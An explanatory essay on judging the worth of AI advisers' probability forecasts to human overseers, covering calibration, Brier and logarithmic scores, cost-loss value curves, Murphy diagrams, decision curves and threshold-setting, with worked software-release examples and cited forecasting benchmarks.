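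Even the full record leaves some doubt about whether the true share of faulty changes in A's 1% group is below the payments overseer's 2% threshold. The group has 6 faulty changes out of 600, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2% at the usual 95% level. The number of cases to collect after deployment grows quickly as the threshold falls.

Chance also makes well-calibrated advisers look slightly miscalibrated. Even if A were perfectly calibrated, the observed frequencies in a sample of 1,000 changes would differ a little from the stated probabilities, and A's reliability term would average about 0.0005. That is more than a quarter of the value that reveals A-biased's error.

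The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors near 0 and 100%, because its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts of solar flares from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but the Korean agency's logarithmic score was infinite because it had given a probability of zero to an outcome that then occurred. The economist Reinhard Selten thought an infinite penalty for such an error was unacceptable. An overseer with a threshold of 2% has more reason to accept that severity than one with a threshold of 50%.

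### How well language models know what they know

Language models are often overconfident, but the size and direction of the error depend on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The models also had to say how likely each answer was to be right. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the hard logic puzzles and underconfident on the easier science and reading questions.

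This pattern makes recalibration difficult. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would correct the average but further lower the confidence on easier questions, which is already too low. An overseer needs a record from the same kind of task, preferably one that separates easy cases from hard ones.

The last set, LifeEval, tests this more directly because the true probabilities are available. A model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and estimates the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, models designed to reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, against 15 points for the others. The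 models date from 2024 and 2025, so these levels may not hold for newer ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including more recent ones, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It put nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and was heavily overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

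ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards resolution and depends on how many answers a model gets right. Their separate comparison of average confidence with accuracy is more informative about calibration. It shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

A model may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the models so that their stated confidence followed the first signal substantially reduced the calibration error. Developers and overseers who can run the model themselves can use this method,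 but someone who only receives the model's answers can't.

### Forecasting against the best humans

Questions about future events are a stricter test because the answers do not exist when the model makes its forecast. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on typical questions from forecasting tournaments.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments that compare AI systems with ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of the same questions without the bots seeing their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combined their forecasts. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's, so 0 means a tie. The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval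 from −4.87 to 2.37.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 against the professionals in the next season. On average, the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability only about 0.3% higher in relative terms than the bot team did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team's score was −20.03, which means the professionals' probabilities were about 22% higher.

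The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives similar results. This benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters once led by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the data could no longer distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing newer AI forecasts with human forecasts from 2024. The company has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the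 institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see market prices, which is a more serious problem for anyone using these results to choose an adviser. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the prompt includes the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than that price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the price, the institute's own baseline models did barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. With it, they did much better, but still worse than if they had copied it. An overseer whose AI sees the engineers' risk ratings should check in the same way whether the AI's probabilities improve on those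 ratings.

When models have no such help, their main weakness seems to be resolution. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without market prices or internet search. On questions resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. For Claude Opus, the reliability term was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215. Perfect recalibration would have improved its score from 0.193 to 0.181 at most. Its forecasts removed 16% of the uncertainty, while adviser A's remove 36%. The tournament bots, which search the internet, would probably do better.

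*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found that calibration was the easier part. The leading models had Brier scores similar to the market's, and a selected group of models was better calibrated than the market.

Success on tournament questions may not carry over to other tasks. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' performance declines on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. He also estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. None of these studies tested forecasts of whether a software change was faulty, so their calibration figures can't replace an overseer's own record.

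### Errors in the tails

The published scores are least informative about very low and very high probabilities. Dominus found that the market price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100% on half of ForecastBench's market questions, so the benchmark contains many forecasts of unlikely events, but its scores are not very sensitive to errors in them. If an event has a 2% chance and a forecaster says 0.5%, the expected Brier score rises by about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of the lead that superforecasters once had over AI.

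Two good forecasters can agree closely by this standard and still lead an overseer to different decisions. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that two specialised AI systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. If those were probabilities that a payments change was faulty, the overseer would release the change on the first figure and hold it on the second.

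## Working out what the AI's advice is worth to one overseer

An overseer can work out what an adviser is worth by adding up the costs of having used it on past cases. Suppose the payments overseer, who loses 50C on every faulty change released, uses adviser A. A rates 400 of the 1,000 changes above the 2% threshold, and holding those costs 400C. The overseer releases the other 600, of which six are faulty, and these cost 6 × 50C = 300C. The total is 700C.

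Without an adviser, an overseer who knows only that 10% of changes are faulty would hold everything and pay 1,000C. With a perfect adviser, the overseer would hold exactly the 100 faulty changes and pay 100C. Relative economic value, V, places an adviser on the scale between these two expenses:

V = (base-rate expense − forecast expense) / (base-rate expense − perfect expense).

For A this is (1,000 − 700) / (1,000 − 100) = 0.33, so A gives the payments overseer a third of the saving that perfect advice would. A value of 0 means the overseer does no better than with the base rate alone, and a negative value means the overseer would have done better to ignore the adviser.

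The internal-tool overseer loses only 2C on a faulty change. With only the base rate to go on, this overseer would release everything and pay 200C. Each overseer applies their own threshold in the table:

| | Payments: expense | Payments: V | Internal tool: expense | Internal tool: V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate only | 1,000C | 0 | 200C | 0 |
| A | 700C | 0.33 | 172C | 0.28 |
| A-biased | 1,700C | −0.78 | 172C | 0.28 |
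| B | 1,000C | 0 | 149C | 0.51 |
| Perfect adviser | 100C | 1 | 100C | 1 |

B has the better Brier score, 0.046 against 0.058, and is the better adviser for the internal tool. But it is worth nothing to the payments overseer, because it never gives a probability below 4%, which is too high for that overseer to release anything.

A-biased's Brier score is only 0.002 worse than A's, but that is enough to make its advice harmful to the payments overseer instead of useful. The overseer releases 250 changes that they would have held on A's advice, because A-biased states the risk as 1.5%. This saves 250C in delays but costs 1,250C in losses, because 25 of the changes are faulty. Vickers and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. Dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by ten would not change how well it ranks patients, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told "4%" and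 might decline a biopsy.

V is a share, not an amount of money. A's V is similar for the two overseers, but A saves the payments overseer 300C per 1,000 changes and the internal-tool overseer 28C. V also leaves out the price of the advice. A saves the payments overseer 0.3C per change, so that overseer should pay no more than that for it.

The estimate for the payments overseer is rough because it depends heavily on six faulty changes among the 600 that A put at 1%. If the true rate in that group were at the bottom of its 95% range, about 0.4%, V would be 0.53. At the top of the range, about 2.2%, V would be −0.07.

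### Why value peaks at the base rate

For a yes/no forecast, two numbers determine V for every possible user. The hit rate, h, is the share of events that the forecaster warned about. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of non-events that drew a warning. Let q be the base rate and t the user's cost-loss ratio, C/L. The average expenses per case, as fractions of L, are then:

- **Base rate only:** the smaller of t (always protect) and q (never protect).
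- **Perfect forecast:** qt, because the user protects only when the event is coming.
- **Forecast:** t[qh + (1 − q)f] + q(1 − h), which is the cost of protecting after every warning plus the loss from every missed event.

Putting these into the definition of V gives one formula for users with t below q, who would otherwise always protect, and another for users with t above q, who would otherwise never protect:

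V = (1 − f) − (1 − h) × q(1 − t) / [t(1 − q)] if t is below q,

V = h − f × t(1 − q) / [q(1 − t)] if t is above q.

In the first formula, the fraction multiplying the misses shrinks as t rises, and it reaches 1 when t = q. V therefore climbs until t equals the base rate. In the second formula, the fraction multiplying the false alarms starts at 1 and grows, so V falls from there. The peak is at C/L = q, where both formulas reduce to

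V = h − f.

A forecast can help a user most when the user's cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, because always protecting and never protecting then cost the same and neither is a good default. The same is true of probability forecasts. Each cut-off that a user might apply turns the probabilities into a yes/no forecast whose value peaks at the base rate. If the probabilities are calibrated and every user picks the best cut-off, the combined value curve peaks there too.

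A's bare recommendations caught 39 of the 100 faulty changes and held 11 of the 900 sound ones. Their value therefore peaks at 0.39 − 0.012 = 0.38, for an overseer whose ratio is 10%. For an overseer whose ratio is 2%, obeying them would cost 3,100C and have a value of −2.33.

The difference h − f is the score that C. S. Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884. The forecasts scored 0.523, so a user could have gained at most 52.3% of the saving from perfect forecasts, and only a user with a cost-loss ratio of about 1.8% could have gained that share. Anyone with a ratio below about 0.9% or above 28% would have lost by following the forecasts.

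Richardson plots V against C/L for ECMWF forecasts, issued five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours. The forecasts covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with C/L near 0.3 gained up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. The position of the curve's peak implies that it rained in roughly three cases out of ten, and its height implies that the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by about 0.4. The curve also shows which users gained nothing, which a single number for its height would not.

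Researchers now use relative economic value to assess AI weather models. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) adapted Aardvark Weather, a model that issues a single forecast, to produce an ensemble. Ten days ahead, the ensemble average had errors about 14% smaller than the single forecast's. For unusually high and low levels of the weather variables, the peak relative economic value rose much more, from 0.07 to 0.32. The peak values apply to the user whose cost-loss ratio lets them benefit most, and users with other ratios gained less.

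### The three advisers across all thresholds

The same calculation for a range of overseers gives a value curve for each adviser:

| C/L | A | A-biased | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.33 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

A's curve crosses B's at a ratio of about 9.5%, so A is the better adviser for overseers with ratios between 1% and 9.5%, and B is better between 9.5% and 84%. Below 1% and above 84%, neither adviser changes any decision. A-biased harms overseers with ratios between 1.5% and 3.6%. Between 3.6% and 10% it is useful but worth less than A, and above 10% it is as good as A.

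Most of the real activities in Richardson's list, such as drying raisins and protecting orchards, are on A's side of the crossing, but gritting roads is on B's side.

### What the Brier score averages

B has the better Brier score because that score averages over all thresholds, and A's advantage covers only a small part of the range.

Consider an overseer with threshold t, and count only the avoidable costs, meaning those above what a perfect adviser would have led to. With L as the unit, a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. Doubling both makes the final result tidier, so the penalty is

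- 2t if the stated probability p is above t and the event does not occur,
- 2(1 − t) if p is at or below t and the event occurs,
- 0 otherwise.

Adding up the penalties for one forecast over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives its Brier score. If the event does not occur, every overseer with a threshold below p has protected needlessly, and the total is the integral of 2t from 0 to p, which is p². If the event occurs, every overseer with a threshold of p or higher has gone unprotected, and the total is the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1, which is (1 − p)².

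Murphy published the connection between the Brier score and the cost-loss model in 1966. As Richardson states it, the Brier skill score equals the overall value of the forecasts to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The calculation also assumes that they all have the same L. B's skill score of 49% means that such a group would collect 49% of the perfect saving in total, but few real groups of users fit this description.

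The assumption of equal losses matters as much as the even spread. An overseer with a ratio of 2% can always hold everything for 0.02L per change, so even perfect advice saves little relative to L. A's lead between 1% and 9.5% therefore improves its Brier score by only 0.0015 relative to B, while B's lead between 9.5% and 84% improves B's score by 0.0140 relative to A. In practice, a ratio is often low because L is very large, so a saving that is small relative to L can still be large in absolute terms.

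Rare events show the effect most clearly. Richardson gives figures for forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which occurred in about 2% of cases. The Brier skill score was 0.06, which looks close to useless, but the peak value was around 0.6. The users who benefited had very low cost-loss ratios. The low skill score would have been a poor reason for the payments overseer to reject such a forecast.

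The choice of score can also affect what developers decide to build. In an idealised study, Richardson found that the Brier skill score hardly improves once an ensemble has more than 30 to 50 members. But when the event was rare and the score was weighted towards users with low cost-loss ratios, adding members could keep improving the score up to several hundred members.

### Other scores, other weights

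The Brier score is one of many "proper" scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) set out a result for yes/no events that they trace to work by Shuford and others in 1966 and by Schervish in 1989. Subject to some technical conditions, every proper score is a weighted average of the threshold penalties above, differing from the others only in its weights. Anyone choosing a score is therefore also deciding, perhaps without realizing it, how much each kind of overseer counts.

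The logarithmic score weights each threshold t in proportion to 1/[t(1 − t)], so the payments overseer's threshold gets about 13 times the weight of the internal-tool overseer's. This makes the score better at showing that A-biased is worse than A, with a gap of 13% compared with 3% for the Brier score. It still ranks B (0.188) above A (0.202), because it also gives weight to all the thresholds at which B does better.

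An overseer who knows the threshold only roughly can restrict the average to the plausible range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* does this by clipping. For a range of 1% to 5%, the overseer raises every probability below 1% to 1%, lowers every probability above 5% to 5%, and calculates the Brier score as usual, then subtracts the score that the true outcomes would get after the same clipping. The result is 0.0012 for A, 0.0021 for B, 0.0022 for holding everything, and 0.0024 for A-biased. This puts A first and shows that A-biased is worse than no adviser, which the ordinary Brier score does not.

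### Reading a Murphy diagram

Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average penalty at every threshold before averaging over thresholds, in what they call a Murphy diagram. The threshold is on the horizontal axis and the average penalty on the vertical axis. Each adviser has a curve, and a lower curve is better. With the doubled penalties, the area under a curve is that adviser's Brier score.

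Each height is twice the difference between what the overseer paid and what they would have paid with a perfect adviser, divided by L and by the number of cases. At the payments overseer's 2% threshold, the height is 0.024 for A, 0.036 for B and 0.064 for A-biased. At a 50% threshold, it is 0.072 for A and 0.049 for B, which are also the shares of changes that each would misclassify.

If one adviser's curve is never above another's, that adviser is at least as good for every overseer who takes the probabilities at face value, and under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. With a finite record, we only need to compare the curves at, and just below, the probabilities the advisers stated. A dominates A-biased. The curves for A and B cross, so neither dominates the other, and some proper scores favour A while others favour B.

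According to a result by Holzmann and Eulert that Ehm and colleagues report, if two forecasters both make ideal use of their information and one has all of the other's information and more, the better-informed one dominates. This is why no overseer can be worse off with A's calibrated probabilities than with its recommendation, which anyone can reconstruct from the probabilities. The result rarely applies to two competing AI products, because each usually picks up something the other misses.

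Both patterns occur in real forecasts. In the solar-flare comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the forecast from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) dominated the Korean one. The Korean forecast and the one from Trinity College Dublin crossed. Trinity's was better for thresholds up to about 30% and the Korean one for thresholds above 50%, although the Korean forecast had the better Brier score. In a comparison of US recession forecasts over 186 quarters by Ehm and colleagues, a survey of professional forecasters did better at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates, but its lead was statistically clear only at low thresholds.

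Crossing curves can also reveal a problem with how people edit an automated forecast. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, studied thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical seas north of Australia, which meteorologists at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology produce by adjusting an automated probability by hand. One day ahead, the adjusted forecasts were at least as good as the automated ones at most thresholds, but worse for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%, with the largest gap at 28%. Loveday and colleagues attribute this to the meteorologists' habit of capping the probability just below 30% to keep it consistent with a separate outlook, which uses the categories no thunderstorm, "possible" and "likely".

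The adjusted forecasts had a better Brier score than the automated ones. But when Loveday and colleagues used a proper score that counted only the two thresholds in the Bureau's outlook, 9.5% and 29.5%, the automated forecasts did slightly better. The choice of score can therefore change whether an organisation concludes, from the same record, that its staff improve on an AI.

### Reading a decision curve

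Medical researchers usually plot a decision curve. It has the same horizontal axis, but higher is better, and the vertical axis shows net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of cases. In the software example, a true positive is a faulty change that the overseer holds, and a false positive is a sound one. The factor t/(1 − t) converts false positives into true positives. At a threshold of 2% it is 1/49, so 49 needless holds cancel out one fault caught.

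The plot normally includes two reference lines, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve is above both lines. For the payments overseer, holding everything has a net benefit of 0.0816, A has 0.0878 and A-biased has 0.0673. A's lead of 0.0061 is equivalent to catching six more faulty changes per 1,000 with no extra needless holds.

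When the usual practice is to treat everybody, Vickers and colleagues recommend converting the gain into interventions avoided. Per 1,000 changes, A releases 594 sound ones and 6 faulty ones, and each faulty release offsets 49 sound ones. This is equivalent to 300 fewer needless holds (594 − 6 × 49) with no extra faults released. In Vickers and colleagues' prostate-cancer example, using a model at a 10% threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any dangerous cancer.

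Only the part of the curve that covers reasonable thresholds matters. Using the prostate model is worse than biopsying everyone at thresholds below 2 or 3%. Vickers and colleagues don't count this against the model, because a prostate biopsy is painful and can cause serious infection, so hardly anyone would want one at so low a risk. They think a threshold that low would be plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer.

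Decision curves, Murphy diagrams and value curves always agree about which adviser is best at a particular threshold. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, prove this for decision curves and Brier curves, which are Murphy diagrams under the name that machine-learning researchers gave them. The conversion is

net benefit = q − (height of the Murphy curve) / [2(1 − t)].

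V contains the same information. It is the adviser's gain in net benefit over the better of the two reference lines, divided by a perfect adviser's gain.

The methods can disagree when averaged over thresholds. Millard and colleagues explain that net benefit holds the cost of a miss constant across users, while the Brier score holds the sum of the two error costs constant. Neither assumption fits their example of prostate screening well. Older men tend to have higher thresholds because a biopsy is riskier for them and they have fewer years of life to gain. Both costs therefore change with the threshold, and not necessarily at the same rate.

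Millard and colleagues also suggest adding a curve for the net benefit a model would have after perfect recalibration. For A-biased, that curve would be identical to A's. The payments overseer could see from the gap between A-biased's current and recalibrated curves at 2% that recalibration could raise V from −0.78 to 0.33. B would have no gap, so the overseer would need a different adviser.

### Decision calibration and the weather models

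An overseer may also want to know in advance what following an adviser will cost. If the payments overseer treats A-biased's probabilities as accurate, the expected cost for 1,000 changes is about 638C, but the actual cost is 1,700C. With A, the expected and actual costs are both 700C. Decision calibration is this match between expected and actual costs, and the difference between them is the cost gap.

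Advice can have a small cost gap and still be worth nothing, as B does for the payments overseer, who expects to pay 1,000C and pays exactly that. A large gap doesn't always mean bad decisions either. On the internal tool, the overseer using A-biased expects a cost of about 130C and actually pays 172C, but makes the same decisions as with A.

Raeth and Ludwig measured both the cost gap and the actual costs when they compared ECMWF's conventional ensemble with the machine-learning model ArchesWeatherGen. Each model supplied 50 forecasts for every day of 2021, up to 15 days ahead. A simulated decision maker averaged the cost of each possible action over the 50 forecasts and took the action with the lowest average cost. Raeth and Ludwig then looked up what that action would have cost in the weather that followed.

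| Task | Decision | What varied | Cost gap, machine-learning model against conventional | Actual costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frost, 15 days ahead | Protect plants or not | Temperature that kills the plants (−4 to 4°C); relative cost of the two errors | From 19% smaller to 15% larger | From 15% lower to 11% higher |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | Protect people or not | Temperature at which harm is greatest (30 to 38°C); relative cost of the two errors | Up to 18% smaller at high temperatures | Up to 9% lower at high temperatures |
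| Wind power | Promise one of ten amounts of power, or switch off | Penalty for delivering too little | Small differences in both directions | Slightly lower |

On the frost task, the cost gap followed the same pattern as the actual costs, with the machine-learning model doing better for hardy plants than for sensitive ones. On the heat task, that model did better at high temperature thresholds, and more so in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. An average over the whole map could have hidden that regional difference.

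The continuous ranked probability score, the standard score for temperature forecasts, gave little sign of this. It adds up Brier scores over every possible temperature cut-off. Each Brier score is an average over cost-loss ratios, so the total averages over all temperatures and all ratios at once.

On the wind task, the rankings stayed closer to those of the standard score, but one changed. For forecasts one day ahead, which matter most in electricity trading, the conventional model had a slightly better standard score, but the machine-learning model had a smaller cost gap when the penalty for delivering too little was high.

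A tendency to forecast too warm or too cold could also help some growers and hurt others. Raeth and Ludwig think this is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences. They found no systematic bias in the forecasts for 10 to 15 days ahead, where the differences were largest, and the differences remained when the two errors cost the same.

Raeth and Ludwig judged each model against a different weather record, so some of the difference between the models may come from the records. They also calculated the cost gap for each forecast and averaged the gaps. An event with a 10% chance either happens or doesn't, so even a perfect probability leaves a gap in every case. Their figures therefore reflect how confident the forecasts were as well as how well calibrated they were. The actual costs don't have this problem and are the better guide to which model a grower should use.

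### When nobody knows the costs

A common objection to measuring value is that nobody has the cost figures it requires. Raeth and Ludwig looked for published cost functions for weather decisions and found none, perhaps because real ones are commercially or politically sensitive. A developer who sells an AI to hundreds of companies can't know each company's costs.

The developer doesn't need to know each overseer's costs. A plot of the whole curve covers every cost-loss ratio and so includes all potential users, as NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* points out. NOAA's example compares a detailed single forecast with a coarser ensemble that needed similar computing power. One day ahead, the single forecast was better only for users whose loss was between two and five times the cost of protection. Three days ahead and beyond, the ensemble was better for everyone, so users could choose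 it without knowing their costs.

When the curves cross, an overseer needs to know only which side of the crossing they are on. For A and B, that means knowing whether a faulty change costs more or less than about 10.5 times as much as holding a change. An overseer who can't judge even that has a more basic problem than choosing an adviser. Vickers and colleagues observe that if nobody can tell whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the model to make decisions.

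The choice is hardest for an overseer whose plausible range of thresholds includes the crossing. Suppose they think a faulty change costs between 5 and 20 times as much as a delay, which puts the threshold between 5% and 20%. Wrongly choosing B would waste up to 295C per 1,000 changes (if the threshold is 5%), while wrongly choosing A would waste at most 45C (if it is 20%). A is therefore the better choice unless the overseer has good reason to think the higher thresholds are much more likely.

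## Setting thresholds when overseers bear different costs

Adviser A saves the payments overseer 300C per 1,000 changes, but only if the overseer sees A's probabilities and holds every change to which A assigns a probability above 2%. If the overseer instead follows A's recommendations alone, which use the common 50% cut-off, the cost is 3,100C, more than three times the cost of holding every change.

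The recommendations are right for 92.8% of the changes, and the internal-tool overseer can do no better than follow them. They don't suit the payments overseer because their 50% cut-off is right for an overseer with different costs. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and points out that the same predictions can support many different recommendations.

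### What a borrowed threshold costs

Let α be an overseer's own threshold, C/L, and let t be the cut-off behind the recommendation. Assume that the probabilities are calibrated. If t is higher than α, an overseer who follows the recommendation releases all the changes with probabilities between α and t, which they should have held. Each of these costs pL on average instead of C. Since C = αL, the extra cost of each one is L(p − α), and the total is

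extra expense = L × Σ (p − α), added up over the cases with α < p ≤ t.

The payments overseer has 250 changes at 10% and 100 at 30%, all between 2% and 50%. The first group adds 250 × 50C × 0.08 = 1,000C, and the second adds 100 × 50C × 0.28 = 1,400C. Adding this 2,400C to the overseer's cost of 700C at the right threshold gives 3,100C, as before.

If the cut-off is too low, the overseer holds changes they should have released, and each one costs an extra L(α − p). An internal-tool overseer who used the payments team's 2% threshold would incur a cost of 412C instead of 172C, which is more than the 200C it would cost to release everything without advice.

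Using another overseer's threshold adds little expense when it is close to one's own. An overseer with a 5% threshold loses nothing by using 2% with adviser A, because A never gives a probability between the two. If an adviser spreads its probabilities evenly, with n cases per unit of probability, the extra expense is nL(t − α)²/2. Halving the gap between the thresholds then cuts the extra expense to a quarter, because half as many cases fall in the gap and the average mistake adds half as much expense.

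Richardson also found that one cut-off did not suit every user of the ECMWF's rain forecasts. He turned the ensemble's probabilities into yes/no forecasts with cut-offs of 20%, 50% and 80%, and plotted the value of each. Users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 gained substantially by acting at 20%, while those with much higher ratios would have lost by acting on such a small chance.

### What to give several overseers

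The simplest solution is to give every overseer the probability and let each apply their own threshold. An overseer whose costs change, perhaps because the payment system is about to enter its busiest week, can then adjust the threshold without asking the developer for a new product.

Some overseers would rather have a recommendation. The developer can issue one for each class of costs, and with adviser A three are enough:

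| Loss from a faulty change | Threshold | Changes to hold | Number held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.28C to 3.3C | 30% to 78% | Those at 78% | 50 |
| 3.3C to 10C | 10% to 30% | Those at 30% or 78% | 150 |
| 10C to 100C | 1% to 10% | Those at 10%, 30% or 78% | 400 |

An overseer who picks the right row does exactly as well as one who sees the probabilities. Outside these ranges, the best policy is to release everything or hold everything. An adviser with many different probabilities would need more classes to match them perfectly, but a few classes would probably provide most of the benefit, because a small mismatch causes only a small loss.

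Forecast categories don't help users whose thresholds are far from the category boundaries. Loveday and colleagues give the example of a city that would cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeded 60%. The Australian thunderstorm outlook can't help with that decision, because its top category, "likely", covers every probability from 29.5% upwards.

A cut-off can also lead people to distort the probabilities it is applied to. Over most of the Australian tropics in summer, the Bureau of Meteorology's procedure is to raise the thunderstorm probability to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, so that a thunderstorm icon appears in the public forecast. Anyone who uses the probability itself then gets the adjusted number. Developers should derive recommendations from the probabilities without changing the probabilities to fit.

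*The Value of AI Advice* proposes tailoring advice more closely to each expert. Its system learns how the expert decides and which advice they tend to accept. It also accounts for how the organisation weighs better decisions against the time spent resolving disagreements, and withholds advice that isn't expected to be worth that time. The system did better than standard advisers in tests that combined real data with simulated behaviour. However, the advice then incorporates the developer's assumptions about the expert and the costs, which the expert may not notice. An overseer who receives such advice should still be able to see the underlying probability.

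### When one cut-off for everyone is defensible

A shared cut-off is reasonable when the overseers' costs are close, or when separate ones would cost more to run than they save. If both teams must use the same cut-off, the best one minimizes their combined cost. Suppose they receive the same mix of changes and C is worth the same to both. Holding a change for each team costs 2C, while releasing one for each costs p(50C + 2C) on average. Holding costs less when p is above 2/52, or 3.8%.

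The shared threshold is much closer to the payments team's 2% than to the internal tool's 50%, because the payments team has far more to lose. With adviser A, the two teams' combined cost would be 1,112C at the shared threshold, compared with 872C at separate thresholds and 3,272C at 50%. The whole increase over separate thresholds falls on the internal-tool team, which would hold 306 sound changes per 1,000. People who see that many needless warnings may start to ignore the justified ones too.

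Equal treatment is a stronger argument when the decisions are about people. A defendant could reasonably object to being jailed if another with the same risk went free because their judges had different thresholds. But a shared recommendation achieves equal treatment only if overseers follow it equally. When Kentucky recommended lenient bail for defendants below a certain risk score, Albright found that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores. Judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation, and the gap between the groups widened.

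### When the overseer's own costs differ from the institution's

So far we have assumed that the overseer bears the same costs as the institution. In practice, an overseer may also expect blame, a lawsuit or a bad performance review, and these depend partly on what the AI recommended.

Suppose the payments overseer sees A's probabilities along with its recommendations. The company penalises the overseer by k for holding a sound change that the AI recommended releasing, but imposes no penalty for releasing a faulty one on the AI's advice. Holding then costs the overseer C + (1 − p)k on average, and releasing still costs pL. Holding is better for the overseer when

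C + (1 − p)k < pL, or p > (C + k) / (L + k).

If k is 5C, the threshold rises from 2% to 6/55, or 10.9%. The overseer then releases the 250 changes that have a 10% risk, which raises the institution's expense from 700C to 1,700C. A-biased caused the same increase by putting the risk of those changes at 1.5%, but here every probability is correct.

The penalty has no effect until it reaches about 4.4C, when the overseer starts releasing the changes at 10%. Above 20C, the overseer also releases those at 30% and so always obeys the AI. A smaller penalty can have the same effect on an overseer who cares less about the company's money. If the overseer counts the company's costs at a tenth of their value, a penalty of 5C raises the threshold to (0.1C + 5C)/(5C + 5C), or 51%.

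A company could easily introduce such a penalty by accident. An overseer who uses the correct 2% threshold overrides 350 of the AI's "release" recommendations, and 295 of the delayed changes turn out to be sound. A manager who checked only how often overrides were justified would see a failure rate of 84%. But the other 55 overrides stop faults that would have cost 2,750C, while all 350 delays cost 350C, so the company is 2,400C better off.

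Now suppose the company does the reverse. It charges the overseer m for releasing a faulty change on the AI's advice and nothing for a needless override. Releasing costs the overseer p(L + m), so the threshold falls to C/(L + m). The effects on the two teams are very different:

| Penalty on the overseer | Payments: threshold | Payments: institution's expense | Internal tool: threshold | Internal tool: institution's expense |
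| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 700C | 50% | 172C |
| 5C for a needless override | 10.9% | 1,700C | 86% | 172C |
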